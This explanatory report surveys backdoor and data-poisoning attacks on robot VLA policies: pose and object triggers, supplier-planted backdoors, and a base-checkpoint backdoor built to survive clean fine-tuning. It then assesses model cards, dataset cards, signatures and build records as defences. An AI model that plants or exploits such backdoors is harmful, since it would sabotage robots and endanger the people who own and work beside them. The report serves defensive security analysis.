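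In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the arm's starting pose as the trigger. Their attacker can poison the fine-tuning data but does not know which model the victim will train. They recorded 100 real episodes for each of five tasks, poisoned 10 percent of them, and tested the policies on the same low-cost type of arm that Bühler and Schutera used. On a pick-and-place task, a poisoned SmolVLA succeeded 87.8 percent of the time from a normal starting pose, compared with 91.0 percent for the unpoisoned version. The poisoned version failed 91.7 percent of the time from the trigger pose. Across all five tasks and five types of policy, the failure rate from the trigger pose was between 89.5 and 98.3 percent. They also propose using the effect to watermark datasets.

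To use this backdoor, somebody has to set the arm's joints before the task begins. Guo and colleagues suggest a maintenance technician, who would have a legitimate reason to do so. That is plausible in a factory, but a malicious technician could also sabotage the arm with ordinary tools. The backdoor's main advantage would be that nobody could find the damage afterwards.

Their main results also lack a control, the failure rate of an unpoisoned policy started from the altered pose. In the Lego experiment, an odd word alone nearly halved an unpoisoned policy's success rate, so the odd pose alone might account for some of the failures here.

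### Fine-tuning by a supplier

*BadVLA (2025)* studies an attacker who controls training. This could be a training service that receives the integrator's demonstrations, or the integrator itself. The attacker has the full weights of an open model but cannot change its architecture or interfere after delivery. The share of poisoned training data matters little here, because the attacker can write the behaviour into the weights directly. The attack leaves the recorded actions unaltered, so a customer who inspected every action value in its own demonstrations would find nothing wrong.

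All the tests in *BadVLA* took place in simulation. The trigger was a red mug. Poisoned versions of OpenVLA completed 95 to 100 percent of LIBERO tasks when the mug was absent. When it was present, they failed every task in three of the four test suites and succeeded 5 percent of the time in the other. The paper also includes a control that Guo and colleagues omitted, in which unpoisoned policies ran with the mug in view. These policies still succeeded at least 93 percent of the time, so the mug itself did little harm.

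When the trigger was present, the success rate of SpatialVLA, another open policy, fell to zero on three tasks in a different simulator, SimplerEnv. Every success rate reported for SimplerEnv is a multiple of ten percent, which suggests as few as ten attempts per task.

When the trigger was present, the arm usually started along the correct path and then drifted until it missed its grasp. To a bystander, this would look like clumsiness. Because the attack does not aim for any particular wrong movement, even someone who examined one failure carefully might not be able to tell it from the ordinary mistakes these policies make.

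An attacker can also make the robot do the wrong task competently, such as placing a box neatly in the wrong bin in the warehouse. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor that makes the policy carry out a sequence of actions the attacker chose. On a real Franka arm, a common research robot, the trigger was a blue cube on the table together with the word "magic" in the instruction. They trained one policy to respond by putting a piece of fried chicken on a plate and another to throw it into a rubbish can. In 200 trials, the arm performed the planted task half the time. Without the trigger, the policies succeeded at their normal work in 60 percent of trials.

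Li and colleagues poisoned 4 percent of the demonstrations, equivalent to two of the warehouse's fifty. Their method needs only altered demonstrations, so a contributor could attempt it too. Across three models in simulation, the models produced the planted sequence in an average of 58.4 percent of triggered runs. Poisoning more demonstrations did not always raise the rate. On π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs actions as discrete tokens, it rose from 28 percent at 2 percent poisoning to 43 percent at 4 percent, then fell to 41 percent at 10 percent.

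In these simulations, a word alone worked better than an object alone, at 66.7 percent against 46.2 percent. Xu and colleagues found the reverse with fewer poisoned episodes. An auditor therefore has no good basis for checking only the instructions or only the images.

When the supplier's fine-tuning is the last training step before delivery, the model gets no later training that might weaken the backdoor. A hash would not help the owner detect the backdoor, since the supplier would compute the hash from the poisoned file.

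### A tampered base checkpoint

If someone poisons a public checkpoint, most users will then fine-tune it on their own clean data, which might remove the backdoor. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed an attack called INFUSE to survive this fine-tuning. Their attacker fully controls the base model before release but never sees the users' data and cannot change the model afterwards. The trigger is again an ordinary object, such as a blue mug.

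To score the attack after the user's fine-tuning, they use a formula for attack success rate (ASR) taken from *BadVLA*:

$$\text{ASR} = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{a_0}{c_0}\left(1 - \frac{a_1}{c_1}\right)\right\}$$

Here $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the shares of tasks that the attacked policy completes without and with the trigger, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the same shares for an unpoisoned policy. The expression in round brackets measures how much the trigger hurts the attacked policy, compared with the unpoisoned policy under the same trigger. The fraction before it lowers the score if the attacked policy has become worse at its normal work.

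On LIBERO-Spatial, a suite of ten tasks with objects in varying positions, the attacked policy completed 95.6 percent of tasks without the trigger and 2.0 percent with it. The unpoisoned policy completed 96.9 and 96.2 percent. So

$$\frac{95.6}{96.9} \times \left(1 - \frac{2.0}{96.2}\right) \approx 0.987 \times 0.979 \approx 96.6\%$$

Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurement on three models, two simulators and a real Franka arm. They ran BadVLA through the same clean fine-tuning for comparison. The success rates below are averages over the tasks or suites in each test:

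| Test after clean fine-tuning | Unpoisoned success, no trigger | INFUSE success, no trigger | INFUSE success, trigger present | INFUSE ASR | BadVLA ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO simulation | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO simulation | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv simulation | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA, real arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

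In simulation, the fine-tuned OpenVLA policy differs from a clean one by 1.4 points, which would give an integrator no reason to worry. The gap for π0.5 is about six points, which an integrator might notice in a careful test, but only with a clean copy for comparison.

The 79.8 percent ASR on the real arm reflects a rise in failures, from more than 70 percent without any trigger to about 95 percent with the mug. It does not mean that the attacker got a chosen movement in four out of five attempts. The highest ASR among the three real tasks, 88.9 percent, comes from putting an object in a box, where success fell from 18 percent to 2 percent. These effects are real, but nobody would deploy a policy that fails four times out of five, and the test does not show how the attack would work on a policy good enough to sell.

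Fine-tuning on clean data weakens ordinary backdoors. When Zhou and colleagues poisoned the whole network, the attack success rate on LIBERO averaged 42.2 percent after clean fine-tuning. When they poisoned only the parts that fine-tuning changes most, it averaged 10.8 percent. The INFUSE backdoor survived because they confined it to the parts that fine-tuning hardly alters, chiefly the vision and language components from the backbone. Those parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that outputs the actions.

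So an integrator should not rely on its own clean demonstrations to remove a backdoor. This may be especially true for SmolVLA, whose developers froze the backbone during robot pretraining. If an integrator also keeps the backbone frozen, its demonstrations cannot change the backbone's weights. Zhou and colleagues did not test SmolVLA, so this is an inference.

Zhou and colleagues' figures for BadVLA conflict with the original paper. *BadVLA* reports average attack success rates of 90.6 to 97.9 percent after further fine-tuning on other LIBERO suites, while Zhou and colleagues measured 31.7 percent. Part of the difference arises because each average in *BadVLA* includes the suite on which the backdoor was planted, but even the lowest figure for a newly learned suite was 71.2 percent. Zhou and colleagues object that BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning, which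 might explain much of the rest. They were also promoting a rival attack, and researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. Until someone without an attack to promote repeats both experiments, the 31.7 percent figure is best treated as a sign that BadVLA can fade.

A hash check would expose a copy of OpenVLA that an outsider had altered, but not poisoning by someone who works for the developer or has taken over the developer's account.

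### How far the results carry

Papers define "attack success rate" differently. When Li and colleagues tested BadVLA, they subtracted the task success rate from one, so every failure with the trigger present counted as a success for the attacker. In the same paper, SpatialVLA policies carrying Li and colleagues' own backdoor completed only 14 to 23 percent of the tasks in one LIBERO suite without the trigger, so they would score about 80 percent by subtraction even if the trigger did nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for better measures. The choice of formula also matters in the Lego experiment, where the policy with one poisoned episode would score 93 percent by subtraction but only about 76 percent by the formula in *BadVLA*, which accounts for the clean policy's own difficulty with the unusual word.

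Attacks also tend to weaken outside simulation. Li and colleagues tested TabVLA, an earlier version of Xu and colleagues' DropVLA, on π0-fast with 4 percent poisoning in both settings. Its success rate with an object or image trigger was 94 percent in simulation and 20 percent on the real arm. BadVLA scored close to 100 percent in its own paper's simulations, but between 54 and 76 percent when Guo and colleagues tested it on a real arm. Lighting and camera angle vary more in a real room, and a mug seen from an unfamiliar side may not work as a trigger. The exception is the planted task in Li and colleagues' own attack, which appeared in 43 to 48 percent of triggered runs on π0-fast in simulation, depending on which of the paper's figures is used, and in 50 percent on the real arm.

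These attacks have had little independent replication. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, November 2026) reports that two published attacks, TabVLA and SilentDrift, did not reliably implant a backdoor when reproduced at their stated 2 percent poisoning rate, though the test used 100 recorded frames and not a moving robot. *BadVLA* reports that simple data poisoning left OpenVLA unable to do any LIBERO task, with or without the trigger, but Xu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both made data poisoning work on the same model and benchmark. Success evidently depends a good deal on small training choices, which an attacker who only contributes episodes does not control.

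That limitation matters most for the community datasets. None of these experiments tested the whole route from a volunteer's poisoned upload, through pretraining and an integrator's clean fine-tuning, to a robot that meets the trigger. Bühler and Schutera stopped before any clean fine-tuning, and Zhou and colleagues started with an attacker who already controlled the weights. A contributor can't confine the poison to the parts of the network where it would survive fine-tuning, so the closest figure is the 42.2 percent that survived when Zhou and colleagues poisoned the whole model. Even that required an attacker with full control of training. This is a guess, but the evidence supports more concern about suppliers and checkpoint publishers than about a single anonymous contributor.

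None of these studies reports a backdoored robot policy found in use. This is only mildly reassuring, because a triggered backdoor may look like an everyday fault. A warehouse owner who saw a robot arm drop a box would most likely suspect the gripper. Nobody could check later whether a trigger had been present unless the integrator had set up the software to save camera images, instructions and joint positions.

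## What model cards and dataset cards disclose

A warehouse owner who suspects a robot's training data will probably start with the model card, the page on which a developer describes a model's purpose, training and limits. Mitchell and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* to help people compare models on fairness and ethics as well as accuracy. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the format's nine sections, which include a basic description of the model, its intended use, test measures, test data, results, ethical concerns and advice for users. Only one of the nine covers training data, and Mitchell and colleagues did not design the format to provide evidence for a security investigation.

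Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those that give an electronic component's operating characteristics and test results. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), their form has more than fifty questions on why and how people collected the data, what it contains, how they processed it and who maintains it. For data about people, the form also covers whether the collectors got it from them directly or through third parties. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that the form already covers part of what a security reviewer needs, and that a few extra questions would supply the rest.

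### What robot developers publish

Developers of robot policies follow these forms loosely. The table below draws on technical papers for OpenVLA, SmolVLA and π0, and mainly on cards for the NVIDIA and Google policies.

| Policy | Robot datasets named | Private robot data | Backbone | Who recorded the data | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Yes | None | Prismatic-7B | Named labs | Training code |
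| SmolVLA | Yes | None in pretraining | SmolVLM-2 | Hugging Face accounts | Training code |
| π0 | Public ones only | About 91% of the mixture, described by robots and number of tasks | PaliGemma | The company, for its own share | Fine-tuning code |
| GR00T N1.7 | No, only a count | Not separated from public data | Cosmos-Reason2-2B | Not given | Fine-tuning code |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | No | Not separated from public data | "On-device Gemma models" | Not given | None mentioned |

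NVIDIA's early-access model card for GR00T N1.7, which another user has copied to Hugging Face, gives the size of the training data as 13 datasets and 21.6 million data points. It describes the collection method as a hybrid of human, robot and simulated data, but does not name the datasets or define a data point. If someone found poisoned episodes in a public robot dataset, a reader of this card could not tell whether GR00T N1.7 was trained on them.

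NVIDIA has published more about the training data outside the model card. In an April 2026 post, NVIDIA (2026) reports 20,854 hours of first-person video of people doing manual tasks. On its developer forum, NVIDIA lists about 32,000 hours of real demonstrations and human video, plus about 8,000 hours of simulation from three named sources. If the 32,000 hours include the 20,854, about 11,000 hours of other real recordings remain. An auditor has to combine three pages that variously count datasets, data points and hours, and the card itself gives none of the hours.

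The card also describes the wrong dataset for one version of the model. That version has extra training on a dataset called Fractal, but the link and description under its heading are for BridgeData V2, the same as those under the Bridge version, apparently because of a pasting error. An auditor who relied on the card would inspect the wrong recordings. Even for the Bridge version, the link leads to a conversion of BridgeData V2 on a community account, so one more party has handled the files.

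Template instructions also survive in the text, including a heading marked for internal use. Beneath it is an energy calculation based on 64 machines with four processors each, running for 120 hours:

$$64 \times 4 \times 120 = 30{,}720 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

That is one of the card's most exact facts about the training run, and NVIDIA may not have meant to publish it.

NVIDIA published a chart of the weights it gave to different data sources for N1.6, the version before N1.7, along with the number of training steps (300,000) and the examples per step (16,384). That makes about 4.9 billion draws in total, so a source with a 1 percent share would have supplied about 49 million of them. The N1.7 card has no such chart, whereas OpenVLA's developers published all their mixing weights.

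NVIDIA disclosed more about a smaller training run in *GR00T H N1.7*, the card for a surgical version of the model. The card identifies the Open-H-Embodiment dataset and the part used for training: 601 hours, about 63,930 episodes, 58 datasets and seven kinds of robot. More than 50 institutions contributed to the full dataset. A hospital's engineers can therefore learn a fair amount about those 601 hours, but much less about the roughly 40,000 hours used to train the model NVIDIA started from.

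GR00T 2 used far more data. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports 402,730 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, 10,184 hours of recordings with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of remotely operated robots. NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of the head-camera video, about a quarter, under a licence that allows commercial use. This is a large disclosure for the field. One person watching for 40 hours a week would need 48 years to see it all, so reviewers would have to rely on samples and software.

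Google publishes the least about its training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes the data in one sentence, as "images, text, and robot sensor and action data", which is true of practically every VLA. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card*, for the first version, contains the same sentence. Both cards mention deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering, but not how much data the filters removed. The developers of OpenVLA and SmolVLA at least stated some of their criteria for choosing recordings.

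The same Google card gives more detail about performance, including a graph in which the success rate with one low-cost arm, the SO101, rises from 6.7 to 53.3 percent as the developers add training data for each task. Google is more exact about the base model of Gemini Robotics ER 2, a companion model that reasons about scenes but outputs text. In that model's card, Google DeepMind (2026) names Gemini 3.5 Flash as the base and refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card, whereas for On-Device 2 it names only a family of models.

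Neither the GR00T N1.7 card nor the On-Device 2 card gives a version or hash for any training dataset, so a reader who identified one of the datasets could not use either card to check whether the stored copy had changed since training.

A better example comes from *ACE-Ego-0* (2026), a paper on a policy that learns from both robots and human video. Its developers list their sources in a table with episodes, frames, hours and the type of action label. For the public datasets, an outsider can check the arithmetic. The entry for Ego4D, a collection of first-person video, gives 23,396,157 frames, and at 30 frames a second

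$$\frac{23{,}396{,}157}{30 \times 3{,}600} \approx 216.6 \text{ hours},$$

which matches the table. The developers also mark the actions for human video as "pseudo-actions", meaning that software estimated them. But the pool of just over 6,000 hours includes more than 1,800 hours that the developers recorded themselves on Galbot robots, and for those hours a reader has only their word.

### How complete cards are on Hugging Face

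Estimates of how many models have a card differ widely, mostly because researchers count different models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that more than 60 percent of all models on Hugging Face have none. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models, though their quality is very uneven. An integrator will almost certainly find a card for a popular checkpoint, but may well not find one for a fine-tuned copy from an unknown developer.

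A model card may omit the training data. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examines machine-readable component lists generated from Hugging Face models. Only 39.35 percent of the lists, or 38,542, contained any dataset information. The share was 64.93 percent among models that refer to a research paper. Most of the better-known robot policies have papers, so they are more likely to include dataset information. But a bare dataset name may count as dataset information, so the share with enough detail for an audit is probably lower.

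Developers tend to fill in what helps someone run the model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scores 100 cards and finds that more than 90 percent cover architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while only about 20 percent cover interpretability. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports a manual review of 500 models' cards, which found gaps even in mandatory fields. Fuller cards correlated only weakly with better performance, so a thorough card is weak evidence of a good model. These studies cover Hugging Face models in general, and cards for robot policies may be somewhat more or less complete.

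### Cards for contributed recordings

When someone uploads episodes with Hugging Face's LeRobot software, the software generates a basic dataset card that lists the robot type, the number of episodes and frames, the frame rate, and the layout of the camera and joint data. The card also has placeholders for a homepage, a paper and a citation. Contributors can add more by hand, but the default card has no field for who operated the arm, where the recording was made, whether people in view agreed to it, or who checked it afterwards.

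The software takes these details from the structure of the files, so they don't show whether anyone poisoned the recordings. If someone uploaded the clean and poisoned Lego episodes as one dataset, an automatic card would list 323 episodes from the right kind of arm at the right frame rate. An auditor who finds a bad upload can use the account name to find others by the same contributor, but a person can open several accounts.

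University datasets usually come with more context. NVIDIA's summary of DROID, for example, lists 564 scenes in 52 buildings. These counts show how varied the recordings are, and an auditor could use them to ask which buildings and teams were involved. The summary omits whether people in view consented and any later review, both of which a full datasheet would cover.

### What a card can support

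A card is the developer's own statement, so it is fairly good evidence that a model was trained on the datasets it lists, but poor evidence that no others were used. A developer has little to gain from falsely claiming to have used a particular public dataset, so if OpenVLA's developers list BridgeData V2, an auditor can reasonably believe them. Omitting a dataset is easier and more tempting, for instance if its licence forbids commercial use. Honest developers also make mistakes, as the Fractal entry shows.

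Nothing in an ordinary model card ties it to the weights. The copied GR00T card names NVIDIA as the developer, although another account uploaded it. There is no sign that this user altered the model, but the card would look the same if they had. An attacker who tampers with a checkpoint can copy the original card, and a better original card makes the fake look more trustworthy. Signed records can partly solve this problem.

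A fine-tuned copy also does not automatically inherit the original model's card. robocurve's *GR00T N1.7*, for example, is a copy trained further for a pair of robot arms. Its publishers name the fine-tuning dataset and disclose, with unusual candor, that they reconstructed the card from files left over from the training run and that it is "not first-hand". This suggests that even a model's publishers may soon lack first-hand records of its training.

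A card helps most against the backdoors described earlier when a contributor poisoned a dataset and someone later exposes the poisoning. The owner of an OpenVLA-based arm could then check in minutes whether the card lists that dataset. If the supplier planted the backdoor during fine-tuning, the card is unlikely to disclose it, because the same supplier would write the card.

### What reaches the warehouse

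Suppose the integrator built the warehouse's policy on GR00T N1.7. It read the model card, trained the model further on its fifty demonstrations and installed the resulting file. The owner received an arm, a manual and an invoice, but not the card, and would learn about the 13 datasets only by asking which checkpoint the integrator had used. Even then, the owner would see the card's current version, which NVIDIA may have edited since the integrator downloaded the checkpoint.

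The integrator could fill most of these gaps by writing one page. The page would name the base checkpoint and its exact version, attach the card as it read on the day of the download, and state who recorded the demonstrations, when, how many they discarded and who reviewed the ones they kept. This is a reasonable amount of work, given that NVIDIA named the dataset for the surgical version of GR00T and documented a training set of about 63,930 episodes. The warehouse's integrator has only fifty episodes to describe, and it has little basis for claiming they are secret because it made them for the owner's own task.

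The integrator can't fill the gaps in NVIDIA's card, however, because it doesn't have the missing information either. Its own page would fully describe the last thirteen minutes of training data but would be vague about the earlier data.

### Arguments for withholding data

The GR00T N1.7 and On-Device 2 cards don't explain their omissions, but the obvious reason is commercial secrecy. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes real humanoid data as costly and slow to collect at scale, and a company that has paid for thousands of hours of it won't want to give it to competitors. The mixing weights may be just as valuable, since a competitor could apply them to its own recordings.

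Competition is a good reason to keep recordings and recipes private, but a weak reason to conceal the names of public datasets, which competitors can already download. Developers can also describe private data without publishing the episodes. Physical Intelligence disclosed the number of robot set-ups and tasks behind π0, and ACE-Ego-0 reports its hours of Galbot data. An auditor can later check such figures against storage records and staff rosters.

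Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold recordings. Video from a home can show faces, children, room layouts and mail. Head-mounted cameras at work also capture colleagues who may have had little say in being recorded. Blurring faces helps but does not hide a distinctive room. NVIDIA's release of 100,000 hours shows that a company can publish some footage of this kind, but not that it could safely publish all of it.

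A developer can disclose how it collected its recordings and still protect the people in them. It can publish the number of operators, the countries, the consent form and the review procedure. It can also give each operator a random identifier and keep the matching names confidential. If an operator recorded poisoned episodes, an auditor can find every other episode from that operator without learning who the person is.

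Publishing data might also help attackers. They can recycle frames from public recordings into poisoned episodes, as in the Lego experiment, and an attacker who read a detailed description of a developer's filters would learn what the filters miss. This is a reason to keep filter settings confidential. The case for hiding datasets is weaker, because an attacker can upload poisoned episodes to a public platform and hope that developers use them. Publication also lets many people look for faults that the developer missed.

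Documentation takes time as well. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, the researchers wrote full datasheets for three popular datasets, concluded that the approach would not scale to a wider effort with limited resources, and used short "data briefs" for the rest. The SmolVLA team would have faced the same problem. At fifty questions for each of 481 community datasets and an assumed two minutes per answer, full datasheets would take

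$$\frac{481 \times 50 \times 2}{60} \approx 802 \text{ hours},$$

about eight times as long as watching all the recordings. Five questions per dataset would take about 80 hours, and the contributors could answer them when they upload. For an audit, the most useful five are probably who recorded the episodes, where, when, whether the people in view agreed, and who has compared the actions with the video.

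For information that remains too sensitive to publish, a developer could open its records to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would read the full dataset list, the storage records and the training logs, and publish only the findings. This would address the objection about trade secrets and much of the one about privacy, provided that the auditor protects the recordings properly. But the owner would have to trust an auditor whom the developer probably pays, and no other outsider could repeat the work.

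The auditor would also need access to more than the files the developer chooses to show, because an auditor who sees only a prepared list can check that it is consistent but not that it is complete.

A more modest arrangement might be easier to agree on. The auditor would keep a sealed copy of the dataset list and, whenever someone discovered a poisoned dataset, say whether it was on the list. The owner of a GR00T-based arm would learn whether GR00T had been trained on that dataset, and NVIDIA would not have to reveal the others. The answer could be wrong if the list were incomplete or inaccurate, so the auditor should compile it from the training logs, preferably before anyone knows which dataset will turn out to be poisoned.

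## Signed files, build records and bills of materials

An auditor who keeps a sealed dataset list may have to show, years later, that nobody has edited it. A cryptographic hash makes this possible. A hash function such as SHA-256 takes a file of any size and returns 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single joint value in a recording gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches the first file's hash. So if NVIDIA published the hash of its dataset list for GR00T, it could keep the list secret but could not later pass off a different list as the original. It should add random characters to the list before hashing it, because otherwise a competitor could guess likely combinations of public datasets and test each guess against the hash.

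### Four episodes and one root value

A *Merkle tree* reduces a dataset of many files to one value. The computer hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one value, the *root*, is left. In a version small enough to check by hand, let the hashes of four episodes be 41, 8, 65 and 23, and combine any two values with the toy rule

$$H(a,b) = (3a + 7b) \bmod 100,$$

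which keeps the last two digits of the sum. Suppose someone edits the gripper commands in the third episode, and its hash changes from 65 to 31:

| Value | Original dataset | Third episode altered |
|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | 41 | 41 |
| Episode 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Episode 3 | 65 | 31 |
| Episode 4 | 23 | 23 |
| Episodes 1 and 2 combined | 79 | 79 |
| Episodes 3 and 4 combined | 56 | 54 |
| Root | 29 | 15 |

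Anyone who wrote down 29 beforehand can tell that the dataset has changed, even if the video looks the same. Comparing the other values shows that the change is in the third episode. A real tree has the same structure, but the toy rule isn't secure, because it's easy to find other inputs that also give 29.

A developer can also use the tree to show that one episode belongs to a dataset without sharing the rest. Someone who has the third episode needs only the values 23 and 79, since $H(65,23)=56$ and $H(79,56)=29$. For the 970,000 episodes behind OpenVLA, such a proof would take 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Showing that an episode is absent takes more work. The developer can disclose every episode's hash, or sort the hashes before building the tree so that two neighbouring entries show the gap where the missing hash would be. But the root covers only the files that someone chose to hash, and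 the training program may have read others.

The files also have to be small enough for a hash check to be useful. LeRobot's newer dataset format packs many episodes into one file, so a list of file hashes would show that a file had changed but not which of its episodes had.

### From a hash to a signature

An attacker who replaces a checkpoint on a website can also replace the hash printed next to it. A digital signature prevents this by tying the hash to a secret that the attacker doesn't have. The signer creates a private key, which stays secret, and a linked public key for everyone else.

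RSA, a common signature scheme, also works with small numbers. Let the public key be the pair 187 and 3, and the private key 107. To sign the root of the four-episode dataset, the developer raises it to the power of 107 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 187:

$$29^{107} \bmod 187 = 6$$

The signature is 6. To check it, a user cubes it to get 216, then subtracts 187 to get 29, which matches the root of the original dataset. A user with the altered dataset would compute a root of 15, so the check would fail.

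An attacker would need the private key to forge a signature for 15. Anyone who can factor 187 into 11 × 17 can work out that key, but the corresponding number in a real key has more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly shown a way to factor one. The user still has to know who owns the public key.

### Signing and checking a checkpoint

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard signature format for models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the format treats a checkpoint as one unit, since a checkpoint is usually a folder of weights, configuration files and other supporting files. The signing program hashes every file and, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, records each file's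 path and hash in a list called a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the result in a small separate file, leaving the model unchanged.

A robot policy's supporting files matter almost as much as its weights. Someone could make an arm reach too far by editing the movement statistics in OpenVLA's configuration file, without changing the weights. A signature over the whole folder would make the edit detectable.

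A developer can sign with a company certificate, an ordinary key pair, or Sigstore, a free public signing service. To use Sigstore, the developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links a new public key to that account. The signing program signs the manifest and discards the private key, so the developer doesn't have to guard it for years. Sigstore then adds the signature, the certificate and a hash of the signed content to a public log. The log is a Merkle tree designed so that outsiders can detect any attempt to remove or change an old entry. It doesn't contain the weights or the training data, so a company can sign a private model without publishing it, though the log may reveal the signer's account name.

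To verify a model, the user supplies the model folder, the signature file, the expected signer's identity and the provider of that identity, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The program checks the signature and certificate, rehashes the files and compares the hashes with the manifest.

The check depends on the integrator having the right expected identity. An impostor who uploads a tampered SmolVLA can sign it with their own account, and the signature will be valid. If the integrator copies the expected identity from the impostor's model card, the check will succeed. The integrator should get the identity from the developer's own website or from an earlier release it already trusts.

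According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the signing tool has an option to ignore files that are in a model's folder but not in the manifest. This is convenient for people who keep notes next to a model, but an attacker could also add a script that the tool would ignore. An integrator should therefore leave the option off when the software may run code from that folder.

After fine-tuning, the developer's signature no longer matches the files, so the integrator has to sign the new folder. The warehouse owner could then ask for the signature to be checked against the integrator's identity at delivery and after each update. If the policy runs on the integrator's server, the owner has no files to check and must rely on the integrator to check them.

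### Records of how a file came about

A signature on finished weights doesn't show how the signer made them. Software companies use *build records* to document how they make their files. The best-known framework, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), defines a format for these records and a set of assurance levels. At the first level, the producer supplies a record of how it built a file. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates each job and keeps its signing key away from the people whose code it runs.

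in-toto, an older framework, connects the records of several steps. The project owner specifies the steps, their order and who may perform them. Each participant then signs an attestation containing hashes of the files that went into a step and the files that came out. For a warehouse arm based on SmolVLA, two attestations might cover the main steps:

$$(\text{backbone } b,\ \text{481 datasets } D) \rightarrow \text{checkpoint } c$$
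$$(\text{checkpoint } c,\ \text{50 episodes } d,\ \text{script } s) \rightarrow \text{policy } p$$

If Shukor and colleagues signed the first and the integrator signed the second, an auditor could compare the hash of $c$ in both. A match would support the integrator's claim that it started from the official checkpoint. If the integrator had instead started from a version that a third party had fine-tuned for boxes, an accurate record would contain a different hash. If the SmolVLA team issued no attestation, the documented lineage would begin at $c$.

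ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post by a developer on the model-signing project's site, points out that a model signature, a SLSA record and a bill of materials can all use in-toto's basic format. An auditor could therefore check all three with much the same software.

Signing a record doesn't make it true. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) reports a discussion among 12 practitioners from nine companies about the security of ordinary software. One participant said that in-toto attestations were not yet reaching customers. Another concern was that producers usually assess their own SLSA level and can make misleading or fabricated claims. The sample was small and the meeting took place in September 2024, but a small robot integrator is unlikely to be ahead of companies that send specialists to such a meeting.

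One way to check an ordinary program file is to rebuild it from source and see whether the result is identical. Some practitioners considered this very hard, and SLSA dropped it as a requirement in version 1.0. It would be even harder for a VLA, because repeating the training run would almost certainly produce different weights.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a research system designed to produce the records automatically as a model is built. A program running beside the training software hashes every input and output. The training code runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that isolates the code and can sign a statement about which code it is running. At the end of each step, the program signs a record with a key generated in that environment and includes the hash of each input's record. These hashes link the records into a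 chain that an auditor can follow from the finished model back to the prepared data.

The checker in Atlas works in three stages. It first confirms that the expected parties signed the records and that the files match the expected hashes. It then compares the recorded operations with the expected ones. Finally, it follows the chain back as far as the auditor's policy requires. Atlas stores the records in a modified version of Sigstore's log.

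Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype by fine-tuning two text models, BERT and a BGE reranker (a model that sorts search results), and found that it added less than 8 percent overhead to training. However, these tests were much simpler than training a robot policy on dozens of graphics processors. They acknowledge that hardware support for graphics processors was still a difficulty and leave distributed training to future work.

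They also argue that Atlas can expose undeclared ingredients. This holds for anything that enters through a monitored step, but a dishonest developer could train a model elsewhere, bring the weights into Atlas as an input and describe them as an ordinary base checkpoint. An auditor could refuse any input without its own recorded history, but would then have to reject every backbone whose developer had issued no records. Whether hardware or mathematics can prove that a stated training run took place is a separate problem.

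### A parts list for the warehouse arm

A *bill of materials* lists a product's components in a form that software can read. Some laws now require software suppliers to keep one. Two formats have fields for AI. CycloneDX can describe machine-learning models and datasets as components and can name the models a model was derived from. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has separate profiles for AI systems and datasets, and a "trained on" relationship that links them. Its dataset profile has a field for the sensors that recorded the data.

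A useful list for the warehouse wouldn't have to be long. The sample below uses invented details and plain headings, and a real file would put the same information in the format's own fields:

| Component | Sample entry | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Installed policy | Box-arm policy, version 3, with a hash of the whole folder | The owner, with access to the arm's computer |
| Base checkpoint | SmolVLA, exact repository version and hash | Anyone who downloads that version |
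| Backbone | SmolVLM-2, exact version | SmolVLA's developers, or anyone who can match the unchanged weights |
| Pretraining data | 481 community datasets, with a version for each | SmolVLA's developers, from their logs |
| Fine-tuning data | 50 episodes, operator A, 3 October 2026, with a root hash | The owner, if the integrator hands over the recordings |
| Fine-tuning run | Script version, 20,000 steps, random seed, machine used | The integrator, from its logs |
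| Robot software | LeRobot, exact version | The owner, with access to the arm's computer |

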